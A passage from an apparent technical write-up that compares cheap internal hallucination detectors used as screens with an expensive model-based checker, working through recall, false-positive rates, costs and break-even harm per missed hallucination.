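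Rescaling the network's confidence could not improve this trade-off, and adding comparisons between sampled answers did not help. Most of the gain over the linear detector came from a better score for each token, and less came from adding up evidence over time. Itkin suggests that hidden states may provide better evidence.

### Screening before an expensive check

A system can screen outputs with an internal detector that uses little compute and send only the flagged ones to a checker that uses much more. Suppose the system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are hallucinations. Suppose also that the checker has 85% recall and an FPR of 0.3%, like Claude Opus 4.7 on the peer reviews, and that its mistakes are independent of the screen's. The second screen in the table uses a high threshold that gives 62% recall at an FPR of 10%, and the last is a much better detector.

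| System | Outputs the checker reads | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone, 90% recall, 48% FPR | 0 | 90 | 4,752 |
| Checker alone | 10,000 | 85 | 30 |
| Screen with 90% recall, 48% FPR, then checker | 4,842 | 77 | 14 |
| Screen with 62% recall, 10% FPR, then checker | 1,052 | 53 | 3 |
| Screen with 90% recall, 5% FPR, then checker | 585 | 77 | 1 |

The checker removes nearly all of the screen's false alarms. But because the screen's FPR is 48%, the checker still has to read almost half of all outputs, nearly all of them correct. The combined system also misses about eight hallucinations that the checker alone would have caught, or fewer if the two detectors tend to catch the same ones. Its recall can't exceed the screen's, however good the checker is, because the screen doesn't pass on hallucinations that leave no internal trace.

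The system is cheaper than checking everything if

cost of screening one output < cost of one check × (1 − share flagged)

With 48% flagged, the screen saves money only if it costs less than about half as much as a check. Token probabilities and probes easily do. In *Features as Rewards*, grading the model's corrections with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. A screen that samples ten extra answers could cost more than the check it is meant to save.

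Using a screen to reduce spending is worthwhile only if the savings exceed the harm from the additional misses. If each check costs one cent and the screen costs almost nothing, checking all 10,000 outputs costs $100, while the system with the 48% screen costs about $48. That system saves about $52 but misses 8.5 more hallucinations on average, so it is worthwhile only if a missed hallucination does less than about $6 of harm. At ten cents per check, the break-even point is about $61.

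Screening is less attractive when hallucinations are common. If 30% of outputs were hallucinations, the same screen would flag 61% of all outputs and save $39, but the system would miss 255 more hallucinations than the checker alone. The break-even harm would fall to about 15 cents per missed hallucination. Checking every output would then usually be better, unless the budget is too small.

Even a weak screen can help when the number of checks is limited. If the system in the first example allowed only 4,842 checks, choosing outputs at random would catch about 41 hallucinations, while choosing them with the 48% screen would catch 77.

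The screen saves more checking on long texts because it can point to individual claims. The probes in *Features as Rewards* flagged roughly ten of 64 claims per text, which would leave a checker about 84% less to verify, but they missed 39% of the hallucinations. The paper proposes using a more expensive verifier only where the probe is unsure, which would save checks on claims that the probe confidently flags. But at a base rate of 1%, the 48% screen sends the checker only 90 hallucinations along with 4,752 correct outputs, so skipping the check for obvious hallucinations would reduce the checker's work by less than 2%.
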